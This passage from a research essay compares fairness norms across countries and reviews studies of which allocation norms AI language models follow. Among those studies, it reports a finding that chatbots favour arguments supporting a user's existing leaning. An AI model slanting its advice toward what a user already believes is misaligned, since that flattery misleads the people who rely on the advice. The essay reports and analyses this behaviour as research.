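For a compatriot and a foreigner, the calculation needs both contributions and group weights. One way to combine them is to extend the model of Cappelen and colleagues and multiply each person's contribution c by the weight α that the divider puts on them. Person 1 then gets

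α₁c₁ / (α₁c₁ + α₂c₂)

Averaged over the sixty countries, people gave compatriots 62.5% and foreigners 37.5%, so these can serve as the weights.

| The two people | Norm | Did 70% of the work | Did 30% and owes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | Need: pay the 40, halve the rest | 30 | 70 |
| Siblings | Equality | 50 | 50 |
| Colleagues | Equity | 70 | 30 |
| The harder worker is a compatriot, the other a foreigner | Equity with group weights | 80 | 20 |
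| The harder worker is a foreigner, the other a compatriot | Equity with group weights | 58 | 42 |

The direction of the last two rows is the best-supported prediction. In every country studied, people on average favour their compatriots when nothing else separates the recipients, although many individuals treat compatriots and foreigners alike. The exact figures are only illustrative, because these studies did not test whether people still favour compatriots when a foreigner has earned the larger share. People who give a lot of weight to earnings might not, and might pay the foreigner 70.

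Equity between colleagues has moderate support. Theories of relationships predict it and many employees prefer it, but Earp and colleagues found that the Americans they surveyed expected mostly hierarchy between a boss and an employee. A manager dividing a bonus may therefore also consider seniority.

The prediction is weakest for siblings. Kittel, Schwaninger and Szendrö (2022) note in *Need-based Justice beyond Close Social Ties* that many researchers regard close ties as crucial to the need norm. But when Germans judged how parents should divide gifts among their grown children, support for equal shares was widespread, although they also accepted a larger gift for a child who was unemployed or had helped the parents. A mother with 100 units to divide could choose either of the first two rows and expect her relatives to find it fair. Anyone who recorded her choice without noting that the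 recipients were her children might mistake her for an egalitarian.

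## How much of the measured difference is disagreement about fairness?

Like the mother's even split, other choices can fit more than one motive. A spectator who leaves 6 dollars with a lottery winner may think the winner should have it, or may not want to interfere. A manager who gives the larger bonus to whoever earned more may want to reward results whatever their cause, or may believe that this person worked harder. So people in two countries can divide money differently and still agree about what is fair. Researchers have tested several explanations of this kind, and the results leave some differences between countries much more doubtful than others as evidence of disagreement about fairness.

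### People who leave the money where it is

Almås and colleagues count a spectator who leaves all 6 dollars with the winner as accepting the inequality. But some spectators may leave the division as it is because they do not want to intervene (choice reluctance), not because they think it is fair.

Suppose a country really has 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and 20% libertarians, and 30% of each group never intervene. The table shows what share of the population would leave the 6–0 division alone.

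| | True share | Leave 6–0 after luck | Leave 6–0 after merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meritocrats | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| Egalitarians | 30% | 9% | 9% |
| Libertarians | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 44% | 79% |

Using their usual subtraction, the researchers would report 44% libertarians, 21% egalitarians and 79% − 44% = 35% meritocrats. The reported share of libertarians would be more than twice the true share.

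In general, if a fraction r of every group never intervenes, the measured shares of meritocrats and egalitarians both shrink to (1 − r) times their true size, and the libertarian share grows by the total they lose. The ratio of meritocrats to egalitarians stays the same (5 to 3 in this example). We can use this for a rough comparison of Norway and the United States. If 57% of Norwegians stopped intervening, Norway's share of egalitarians would fall from 35.6% to the American 15.3%. But its share of meritocrats would fall from 42.5% to about 18%, well below the American 37.5%. Reluctance that is equally common in all three groups therefore can't by itself explain the difference between the two countries.

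China is a harder case. Belguise and colleagues tested for choice reluctance there by varying the starting division. They recruited 337 students at elite Chinese universities and 233 at French ones, and had them divide 12 pieces of money between two real workers. The starting split was 12–0 in the winner's favor for half the students and 7–5 for the other half. Each student made the decision in seven situations, including a lottery and a performance contest. Someone who likes large inequalities should move money to the winner when the split is 7–5, while someone reluctant to choose should tend to keep either split.

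According to the paper's latest version (June 2025), the Chinese students kept the starting division in 34% of decisions and the French students in 16%. The regression estimates imply that the Chinese students kept the 7–5 split about half the time, compared with 27% for the French, and the 12–0 split about 18% of the time, compared with 6%. Among all students in the lottery situation, 21% of those who started from 12–0 kept it, but only 3% of those who started from 7–5 switched to 12–0.

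A libertarian might also keep both splits, since both came from the same lottery, but should keep them equally readily. The students were less willing to keep 12–0 than 7–5. Belguise and colleagues conclude that students weighed their reluctance to change a split against how unfair it looked. That is plausible, though some students who kept 7–5 may have thought it close enough to fair.

The researchers then compared how much less the loser received after a contest than after a lottery, with and without the decisions that left the split unchanged.

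| Loser's reduction under merit, in pieces out of 12 | China | France |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Without decisions that kept the starting split | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Without students who kept it in either situation | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The Chinese figure is statistically significant only after the exclusions. So the Chinese students who changed the division did distinguish between luck and merit, though apparently less than the French did.

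But dropping everyone who kept the split can bias the comparison. It removes 259 of the 570 students in the last row, leaving only those who disliked the starting division enough to change it. If changing it is more uncomfortable for Chinese students, those who did so may have been unusually unhappy with it, while the French students who changed it may have been only slightly unhappy. Belguise and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The size of the increase also suggests that reluctance isn't the only factor. If the people who kept the split were a random third of the Chinese students, dropping them would raise the gap from 0.12 to about 0.17, not to 0.39. But both estimates are imprecise, so this isn't conclusive.

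The results also depend on the starting split. Among students who started from 12–0 and changed it, the Chinese and the French gave the loser similar amounts in almost every situation. Among those who started from 7–5, the French nearly always moved to 6–6, while the Chinese generally chose a more unequal split. Reluctance alone doesn't explain why Chinese students who were willing to act chose differently from the French.

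To use everyone's choices, the researchers built a model in which each student has a preferred amount for the loser, y\*, and a personal cost c of changing the starting amount d. The student gives y\* if |y\* − d| is greater than c, and otherwise leaves d. Students' preferred amounts differed between luck and merit by an estimated 0.39 pieces in China and 0.64 in France. When the researchers set c to zero, the estimates were 0.13 and 0.41. The model depends on strong assumptions about how preferences and costs vary, and the uncertainty ranges for the two countries overlap widely.

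Part of the difference in reluctance to change the starting split may come from the software. The French students had to click on the slider before they could continue, and the Chinese students did not. This can't explain differences among the Chinese students, though. Children of small-business owners were 20 percentage points less likely than children of farmers to keep the starting split, but among those who changed it, both groups gave the loser similar amounts.

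Choice reluctance therefore probably makes China look less meritocratic than it is. The size of the effect is unclear because elite students don't represent the adults in the sixty-country survey well. In the simple model with a fixed fraction r, reluctance would have to be extremely common to hide a large meritocratic majority. If r were 18%, the share of decisions in which Chinese students kept 12–0, a country with 50% meritocrats would still appear to have 41%.

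### Beliefs about who earned the money

Spectators in the sixty-country study knew whether a lottery or a contest had decided the earnings. Outside such experiments, people usually have to guess, so two meritocrats with the same information can still disagree.

Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2021), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, studied this with 222 students at George Mason University in Virginia. One worker in each pair had earned 20 dollars and the other nothing, and the students learned only how likely it was that the higher earner had performed better. Consider a meritocrat who thinks the better performer should get everything. If p is the probability that the higher earner is that person, the meritocrat chooses the higher earner's share s to make

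p (1 − s)^α + (1 − p) s^α

as small as possible. The exponent α measures how much worse one large mistake seems than two smaller ones. When α is greater than 1, the answer satisfies

s / (1 − s) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(α − 1))

With p at 75%, someone with an α of 1 gives the higher earner all of the money, someone with an α of 2 gives 75%, and someone with an α of 10 gives about 53%. These three people agree about fairness and about the odds, but the first leaves the earnings as they are and the third divides them almost as an egalitarian would.

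About three-quarters of the students were meritocrats by the researchers' definition, and their median α was 2.5. When the meritocrats were certain that the higher earner had performed better, they moved an average of 11.5% of the money to the other worker. When the higher earner was no more likely than the other worker to have performed better, the meritocrats moved 47.4%.

The researchers also surveyed about 1,000 people each in the United States and Norway. They asked how to divide a 200-dollar bonus when there was a 75% chance that Andrew had done the best job and everyone agreed that the best performer deserved the whole bonus. Americans gave Andrew 70% on average and Norwegians 64%. Norwegians also agreed less that people with higher incomes have usually done a better job (3.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.2 for Americans). Some of the difference in how much redistribution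 Americans and Norwegians want may therefore come from different beliefs about whether higher earners did better work, and from different levels of caution when that is uncertain.

The same surveys also found a difference in norms. Norwegians rated the fairness of income from luck at 2.2 out of 10 and Americans rated it at 4.1, while they agreed almost exactly about income from hard work. This matches the difference in their choices as spectators, and the survey question had no starting division that people reluctant to intervene could leave unchanged.

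People also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. *Fairness and limited information* (Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden, 2022) describes an experiment in which workers earned one point for each task they completed, plus or minus a random number. The spectators were 425 Norwegian students who knew how performance and luck varied among the workers. Some also saw each worker's performance and luck, while others saw only each worker's total.

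To see how this can go wrong, suppose workers complete 60 tasks on average, and a spectator sees totals of 80 and 40. A high total probably includes some good luck, so the best estimate lies between the total and the average. In this experiment, the best estimate gives a weight of 0.56 to the total and 0.44 to the average. That makes the estimates about 71 and 49 tasks, and a meritocrat should divide the 120 points accordingly. A meritocrat who ignores the totals will assume that both workers did 60 tasks and split the points evenly, like an egalitarian. One who assumes that luck played no part in the totals will leave the workers with 80 and 40 points, like a libertarian.

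The researchers estimated the share of each fairness view in two ways from the same choices.

| | Assuming everyone uses the evidence correctly | Allowing for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Meritocrats | 65% | 81% |
| Egalitarians | 11% | 4% |
| Libertarians | 24% | 15% |

The second column is almost identical to the estimates from spectators who had full information. It also fits the guesses about performance that the researchers collected separately. At least in this group, someone who ignored mistaken beliefs would greatly overstate how much the students disagreed about fairness.

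These errors are less likely to explain the sixty-country results, because those spectators knew the source of the inequality. They matter much more when people judge real incomes or read a story that leaves out why one person earned more.

### What people count as a contribution

Like the Paris bank clerks and their managers, two people can both favour equity and still disagree about what counts as a contribution. Morris and Leung mention seniority as something that may count in one society but not in another. Suppose Ana has worked at the company for 2 years, Ben for 4 and Carl for 14. A manager who gives equal weight to work done and years of service would divide the 900 like this:

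| | Share of the work | Share of the years | Pay for work only | Pay for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 10% | 540 | 315 |
| Ben | 30% | 20% | 270 | 225 |
| Carl | 10% | 70% | 90 | 360 |

Carl gets the most even though he did the least work. The manager is following equity, but a researcher who recorded only the work and Carl's medical bill might conclude that the manager puts need first.

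This is a real disagreement about fairness, unlike a difference that comes from reluctance to choose or from a mistaken belief. Researchers are wrong only if they describe it as a disagreement between equity and some other norm.

People also disagree about how to reward effort that depends on circumstances. In *Shallow Meritocracy* (2021), the economist Peter Andre had Americans judge how much money workers deserved when some had been given less incentive to work hard, through no fault of their own. The participants still rewarded effort at the same rate, whatever the workers' circumstances. Some did so on principle. Others understood that circumstances affect effort but did not adjust for this because they could not tell how hard the disadvantaged workers would otherwise have worked. The two groups made the same choices but would react differently to better information.

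People do respond to a disadvantage that affects the result directly. In one of the situations Belguise and colleagues used, the loser had faced an arbitrary obstacle. Students who started from 12–0 gave this loser an average of 5.4 pieces in France and 4.2 in China, compared with 3.6 and 3.4 for the loser of an ordinary contest. In both countries, this was also more than the loser of a lottery got, so students seemed to think a rigged contest worse than pure chance. Chinese students also gave the loser more when the winner had completed only one more task, although consistent libertarians would have ignored both the obstacle and the narrow margin.

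### Questions that mean different things

Differences can also come from the questions themselves. A study has measurement equivalence if people who hold the same view give the same answer in every country and language it covers. Careful translation doesn't guarantee this, so researchers need to check, for instance, whether answers to related questions are correlated in the same way in each country. Silva and Caetano found that such checks were often missing from the 74 papers they reviewed.

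People in different countries may take even a well-translated experiment to be about different things. When Belguise and colleagues asked students what their study was for, about 30% of the Chinese students said it concerned pay or bonuses in a company, compared with fewer than 10% of the French. About 30% of the French students mentioned merit, compared with around 5% of the Chinese. Some Chinese students may therefore have decided as a manager would, considering what would work in a firm. On Deutsch's account, that alone could lead people with the same outlook to choose different norms.

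Sometimes the survey question itself differs between countries. *Great Plains, Few Peaks* (Bechert and Osberg, 2026) uses a 2019 survey that asked people in 34 countries what various jobs should pay. The survey asked about pay before tax in 18 countries and after tax in 16. The paper argues that taking the ratio of two jobs' pay controls for such differences, but that holds only if both jobs face the same tax rate. Suppose someone wants a company chairman to earn 300,000 before tax and a factory worker 30,000, a ratio of 10. If they pay 45% and 15% in tax, the ratio after tax is about 6.5. The same view would therefore look more egalitarian in a country where the survey asked about pay after tax.

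The method can affect the measured share of meritocrats more than the country does. By the survey definition of Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 80% of Norwegians and 66% of Americans are meritocrats. Based on the choices spectators made in the earlier experiment, the figures are 42.5% and 37.5%. Norway has the higher share both times, although the difference in the experiment was not statistically significant. But comparing the American survey figure with the Norwegian experimental figure would make Americans look more meritocratic.

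Student samples are another problem, because universities select different people in different countries. In the study by Belguise and colleagues, 16% of the Chinese students had a parent who worked in agriculture, compared with 3% of the French. Comparing the two groups therefore partly means comparing family backgrounds. But elite students in both countries have spent years competing in exams, which could make them more alike than the two populations are.

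### Variation within and between countries

Even when a difference between countries is real, it may be small compared with disagreement among people in the same country. Bechert and Osberg took 51,582 respondents and calculated the ratio between what each respondent thought the chairman of a large national company and an unskilled factory worker should earn. Differences between country averages accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in these ratios. The rest was within countries, and most of that came from the fifth of respondents in each country who favoured the largest ratios. They conclude that a fairly egalitarian majority holds similar views almost everywhere, and that countries differ mainly in how far an inegalitarian minority departs from those views.

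The 4.9% makes countries seem more alike than they are, because variance depends heavily on extreme answers. Suppose two countries have 100 people each. In one, 99 people want a ratio of 2, in the other, 99 want a ratio of 8, and the remaining person in each wants a ratio of 1,000. Differences between the countries account for less than 0.1% of the variance, even though you could tell from almost anyone's answer which country they live in.

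Many of the actual answers were extreme. In Taiwan and Venezuela, 1% of respondents favoured pay ratios above 1,600. The median, which extreme answers hardly affect, ranged from 2.0 in Norway to 6.3 in the United States and 16.7 in Taiwan. Three-quarters of the Taiwanese wanted a ratio of at least 7.1, while nine-tenths of Norwegians wanted no more than 5. This is a large disagreement about fair pay, but all these medians are far below the actual American ratio, which Bechert and Osberg put at about 372 for the median large company. Majorities in every country would presumably find that ratio too high.

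A large difference between two shares can also look trivial when expressed as a percentage of variance. After a lottery, 78.4% of Norwegian spectators and 53.5% of American ones divided the money equally. This is among the largest differences in the field, yet with equal numbers from each country, nationality would account for only about 7% of the variance in whether someone equalised. An assistant trained on one of these populations would still give noticeably different judgments from an assistant trained on the other.

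As in the study of universalism, careless answers add to the within-country share, and so do misunderstandings and differences in beliefs. If half of the within-country variation in fair pay ratios were noise of this kind, the share between countries would rise from 4.9% to about 9%, and most of the disagreement would still be among people in the same country.

Research on culture and work has found effects of a similar size, although it measures something else. *More alike than different?* (Field, Bosco and colleagues, 2021) used a database of more than a million published correlations to study how much 136 relationships, such as the link between job satisfaction and the intention to quit, vary with culture. Six ways of classifying countries, including Hofstede's scores, each explained about 5 to 7% of the variation in findings. Simply dividing the world into geographic regions explained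 at least as much as the cultural models did.

None of this concerns how people divide money, so it is only indirect evidence about fairness norms, but it does show why sample size matters. Culture typically changed a correlation by about 0.06, for example from 0.25 to 0.31. Researchers would need 8,728 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. Effects on the division of rewards may well be larger. Even so, studies testing whether friendship or scarcity affects people more in one country than in another have often had only a few hundred participants, so many of their conflicting results could be due to chance.

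### Which differences survive

We can't infer a person's fairness norm from one choice alone, because other things also affect the choice. Using impartial spectators avoids the problem of temptation that Fehr and Wu call unsolved, but a spectator's decision still depends on their beliefs about the workers, their understanding of the task and their willingness to intervene, as well as on their norm. The grades below reflect how well a difference in norms explains each measured difference, compared with these other explanations.

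| Difference | Main doubt | Evidence for a difference in norms |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegians accept less inequality from luck than Americans | Choice reluctance, which does not fit the pattern of choices | Strong |
| People in some countries favour those close to them more than people in others do | Hypothetical questions; even splits as a way to avoid choosing | Moderate |
| Bangladeshis equalise more than others when the winner was more productive | They may imagine a narrower win | Moderate |
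| The Chinese distinguish less between luck and merit than people in Western countries | Choice reluctance | Weak to moderate |
| Indians distinguish little between luck and merit | Choice reluctance, which the study of China and France did not test in India | Weak to moderate |
| Indians give need more weight than Americans when dividing a bonus | Small samples and conflicting studies | Weak |
| Collectivist societies in general prefer equality to equity | Nationality as a stand-in for culture; different ideas of contribution | Very weak |

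The difference between Norwegians and Americans gets the highest grade because it appears both in decisions about real money and in direct questions about whether income from luck is fair. Bangladeshi spectators had to act to equalise, so any reluctance to intervene would have made Bangladeshis look less egalitarian than they are.

A useful next step would be to repeat the sixty-country experiment in India and China, with half the spectators starting from an equal split. If most Indian spectators then kept the equal split after a lottery, their tolerance of inequality in the original study would look mainly like reluctance to change the split they were given. If many moved the money to the winner, that would be much stronger evidence that they think the winner should have it.

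## Which allocation norms do AI models follow now?

A single choice rarely reveals which fairness norm a person or an AI model follows. A model may call one division fair when asked about it, argue for a different one when advising a user, and produce a third when dividing things itself. In recent studies, models playing a recipient were stricter than people about what share they would accept. Models dividing things for others often chose the division with the largest total benefit, and a chatbot giving advice tended to favor the user's existing view.

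### Judging a share of pirate treasure

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada. Each person had answered ten questions about four pirates dividing ten items. The participant played one of the pirates and learned what each item was worth to them and which items they got. Each model answered every person's ten questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 answers per model.

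The divisions differed in which criteria from the mathematics of fair division they satisfied. In one example question, the player values the ten items at 241 in total, with 58 for their own bundle and 17, 73 and 93 for the other three.

- **Envy-freeness:** nobody values another person's bundle more than their own. The player would rather have the 73 or the 93, so this division fails.
- **Proportionality:** each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total, by their own valuation. A quarter of 241 is 60.25, so 58 falls just short.
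- **Envy-freeness up to one good:** the envy disappears if you remove one item from the other person's bundle. Without its diamond, the bundle worth 93 is worth 53, and without its silver brick, the one worth 73 is worth 25. The player's share passes.
- **Proportionality up to one good:** one more item would bring the person up to 1/*n*. Here any item worth 3 or more would do.
- **Maximin share:** the person gets at least what they could guarantee by sorting the items into *n* bundles and then receiving the worst one. The player could guarantee 57, so 58 is enough.

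An envy-free division is always proportional, because if no bundle is worth more to you than your own, yours is worth at least the average. Despite its name, proportionality doesn't depend on how much each person contributed. When people divide money, both criteria require equal shares, so Ana, Ben and Carl would each have to get 300.

The table shows how often each model's answer matched that of the person it was paired with, and how often people and models treated a share as fair when they could see the whole division. Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable. Others asked whether the player wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair.

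| | Agreement with individual people | Fair when asked "acceptable?" | Fair when asked "keep or swap?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 25% | 46% |

Larger models did not agree with people more. Phi-4-14B, the smallest of the seven models whose size is public, agreed with people most, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, agreed least. Much of the disagreement arose because models were stricter than people, who accepted 73% of shares while the most advanced models accepted fewer than a third. A program that always answered "yes" would have matched people on 73% of those questions. The most advanced models nearly always accepted envy-free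 divisions but almost never accepted divisions that met only relaxed versions of envy-freeness, which people accepted about half the time.

The wording of the question also affected judgments. People and most models judged fewer shares fair when they could swap, though DeepSeek-R1 judged more of them fair. Models also approved fewer shares when asked whether they were "fair" rather than "acceptable". In the written reasoning of three models, the criterion depended mainly on the question. When the models saw only their own bundle, they usually checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly looked for the bundle worth most to them, unless the division was already envy-free.

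When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. The models were playing someone with a stake in the outcome, so these answers are a poor guide to how they would divide things as impartial spectators.

Han and colleagues then trained Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B on the human answers. Phi-4-14B improved on the questions about acceptability, but only by giving the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. Han and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset. Their measure of agreement also gives higher scores to models that always choose the most common answer. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that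 always accepts it matches a random person 75% of the time, while a model that accepts it 75% of the time, as people do, matches only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

### Dividing things for other people

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) usually places the model in a role closer to a spectator's. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that people had solved in a 2007 study, and asked for the fairest division 100 times per problem. One problem involves dividing three items and 5 units of money among three people.

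| | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 | Value to person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 45 | 35 | 50 |
| Item B | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| Item C | 25 | 25 | 45 |

Suppose person 1 gets A, person 2 gets B and person 3 gets C. If person 2 also gets the 5 units of money, everyone's share is worth 45 to them. This division is called equitable because each person values their own share equally, but the term is unrelated to equity. Person 3 would still prefer A, which is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes the envy and makes the shares worth 45, 40 and 50 to their owners.

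Of the human participants, 55% chose the first division and 13% chose the second. GPT-4o chose the first in 8% of its answers and never chose the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the first in 2% of its answers and the second in 4%. The other two models never chose either.

Across the problems, the models seldom equalised what people got, even when the researchers made the gaps much larger. They more often produced divisions that were envy-free, or in which no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Llama 3 70B's most common type of answer maximised the total value. The models' explanations describe giving items one by one to people who value them highly. In the example, giving each item to whoever values it most would leave person 1 with nothing and raise the total by only 5.

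Some models may propose unequal divisions partly because they fail to find the equal one. In one problem, GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts, but chose it more than 80% of the time when it appeared on a list of options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar reversal. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B hardly ever chose equal divisions even from a list, so difficulty finding them can't explain those models' answers.

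Assigned personas had a weak effect. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it minimised inequality in about 17% of its answers, and the other models did so less often. Because GPT-4o readily chose equality from a list, its low rate here again looks like trouble constructing the division.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may solve such problems much better. But other models also favor total benefit. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah's *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* found that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to raise collective welfare instead of distributing benefits equally.

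### Need, luck and merit

The pirate game and the problems used by Hosseini and Khanna leave out need and past work, and neither study compares cultures. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing need. It gave 208 medical cases to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In each case, the model chose between two defensible actions that served different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes and sharing scarce resources fairly. Every model chose the action labelled "justice" more often than any other kind, in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered it.

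Zhao and colleagues' coding makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the models favour equal distribution over need. They labelled an action "equality" if it weighed whether a very expensive therapy, perhaps 2 million dollars a year, was justifiable given how much of a limited budget it used. Someone could refuse to fund that therapy because the money would save more lives elsewhere, or because other patients are sicker, without believing in equal shares. The "need" label covered concern for *other* patients who were worse off. These labels do not measure need in the ordinary sense, which a model would be following if it gave Carl a larger share for his medical bill.

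GPT models also had 5.7 times higher odds of choosing the patient's autonomy when the case named an individual decision-maker than when it named a committee. The type of dilemma may explain part of this difference, because the researchers did not vary the decision-maker within otherwise identical cases, and nearly all the answers about justice came from cases with committees.

In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), five models judged how one player had split 30 dollars with another. A model could accept the split and collect 10 dollars, or give up some of that payment to wipe out the first player's earnings. Several models punished unfair splits much as people do. This shows that they respond to inequality between others, but not whether they accept it more readily when someone has earned it. Researchers could test this by giving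 a model the sixty-country task and comparing how much inequality it leaves after a lottery and after a contest.

### What a chatbot advises

Users who ask for advice often already have an opinion. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in thirty kinds of task, including redistribution and dictator games. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot before choosing, and others chose without a chat.

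The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. If Ana leans toward equity and Carl toward need, each would probably hear more arguments for their own side. The researchers found about the same average slant when they sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies.

Yet compared with no chat, the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Even slanted advice contained arguments and facts that participants had not considered. Prompting the chatbot to agree more reduced this effect. These are averages over thirty tasks, and the effect on redistribution choices alone could differ.

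The slant also makes advice an unreliable measure of a model's norm. Someone who read only Ana's chat might conclude that the model favours equity, and someone who read only Carl's might conclude that it favours need.

### Whose values models resemble by default

Much more research compares models with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work. Researchers often place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing survival and security to valuing self-expression and tolerance.

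*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an evaluation of five older GPT models, which found that their answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering as a "typical person" gave answers resembling those of Catholic European countries. Which countries the answers resemble varies with the models and the prompt, but both groups are Western.

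Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four newer models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model to predict the distribution of a population's answers to ten survey indicators. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. The average country is only 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so the world average would have been a better guess than the models' default answers.

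A model that gives Western answers about religion and tolerance doesn't necessarily follow Western fairness norms. Norwegians and Egyptians differ greatly in how religious they are, yet both were among the most averse to inequality caused by luck in the sixty-country study.

### Accurate answers or caricatures?

Naming the country reduced the average error a great deal, to between 0.15 units for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.24 for Qwen3.6-Plus. None of the four models significantly exaggerated the differences between countries. Claude Opus 4.8 placed countries too close together, with only 65% of the true spread on the scale from traditional to secular values.

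Accuracy varied by country, with an average error of 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. The answers best matched surveys that were, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and adding the year to the prompt didn't fix this.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller improvements, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Their models had to pick one answer to each of 101 survey questions, in seven languages and for 13 countries. The researchers measured the gap between a model's answer and the distribution of answers in that country. The table shows how much of the original gap each kind of prompt closed, with Egypt as an example. A negative number means the gap grew.

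| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in Arabic, no country named | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| "I am from Egypt" | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| How would someone from Egypt answer? | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

A single answer can't fully match a country's distribution of answers unless everyone there agrees. If people split evenly between two options, either answer is 0.5 away from the distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing prompts is still useful, and three of the four models did best when the prompt asked for a prediction, which is similar to what Daryani and colleagues asked for. So a model may be able to predict roughly how Egyptians answer a question and still barely change its own answer for an Egyptian user.

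The survey questions closest to fairness norms concern redistribution and the responsibilities of the state. When asked for a prediction, GPT-5.4's answers to these questions moved 0.165 closer to the country's average on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved 0.037 further away. Supporting government redistribution differs from choosing how to divide a bonus, so even GPT-5.4's improvement is only indirect evidence about allocations.

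Language can affect how models divide money, though the evidence is thin. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports results for models playing the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. With one version of the prompt, the second player's payoff in Gujarati differed significantly from that in English and Hindi. The first player's payoff did not differ significantly between any two languages. Since a model in this game is bargaining for itself, a change in payoffs may reflect a change in tactics rather than in fairness norms.

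Even when a model gets a country's average right, it can make that country's people look too much alike. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that models' answers for a country were much more concentrated than those of its people. This could hide differences in fairness norms. After a lottery, most spectators in both Norway and the United States divided the money equally, but the Norwegian majority was much larger. A model that always gave the most common answer for each country would divide the money equally every time for both, so its answers would not show this difference.

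## Whose judgments should be collected, and with what questions?

When a model gives the most common answer for each country, developers can't see how many people there disagree with that answer. Models also imitate some countries better than others. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that these gaps have no consistent link with how much people within a country disagree, so developers can't easily predict where the imitation will fail. To find out what people think is fair, developers still have to ask them, and the usual way of asking is poorly suited to this.

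### What a comparison leaves out

In the standard comparison task, the developer records only which option a rater picks. A rater who prefers an equal split of the 900 to a division by work done may believe in equality, may have pictured the three people as friends, or may suspect that Ana just had the richest clients. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for unrecorded facts that change a person's judgment.

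The experiments described earlier suggest at least five facts that a developer should record.

| Left unrecorded | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source of the inequality | Norwegians equalise much more often after a lottery than after a contest |
| Relationship | Chinese participants treated friends more generously than colleagues |
| Resource | Canadian students thought equity fairer than German students did for money, but not for praise |
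| The rater's own stake | Norwegian teenagers' family background affected their choices as spectators but not as stakeholders |
| Default option | Chinese students kept a 7–5 split about half the time |

The answers that raters choose between matter too. If both answers divide the money by work done, a rater who would pay Carl's medical bill first can't express that view. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this happens often with other values. They sampled four answers to the same everyday request from a model, as developers usually do, and on average only 15% of these sets included an answer with traditional values. When they told the model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, 60% of the sets did. For allocation questions, a developer could make sure that each set includes an answer based on equity, one based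 on equality and one based on need.

### What the existing datasets contain

Developers have long relied on small groups of raters. Anthropic's best-known public dataset, from 2022, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, and Zhang and colleagues note that 28 of those people made most of the judgments. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says very small pools of raters are still common.

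In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited much more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, nearly all in English. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about issues that divide their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

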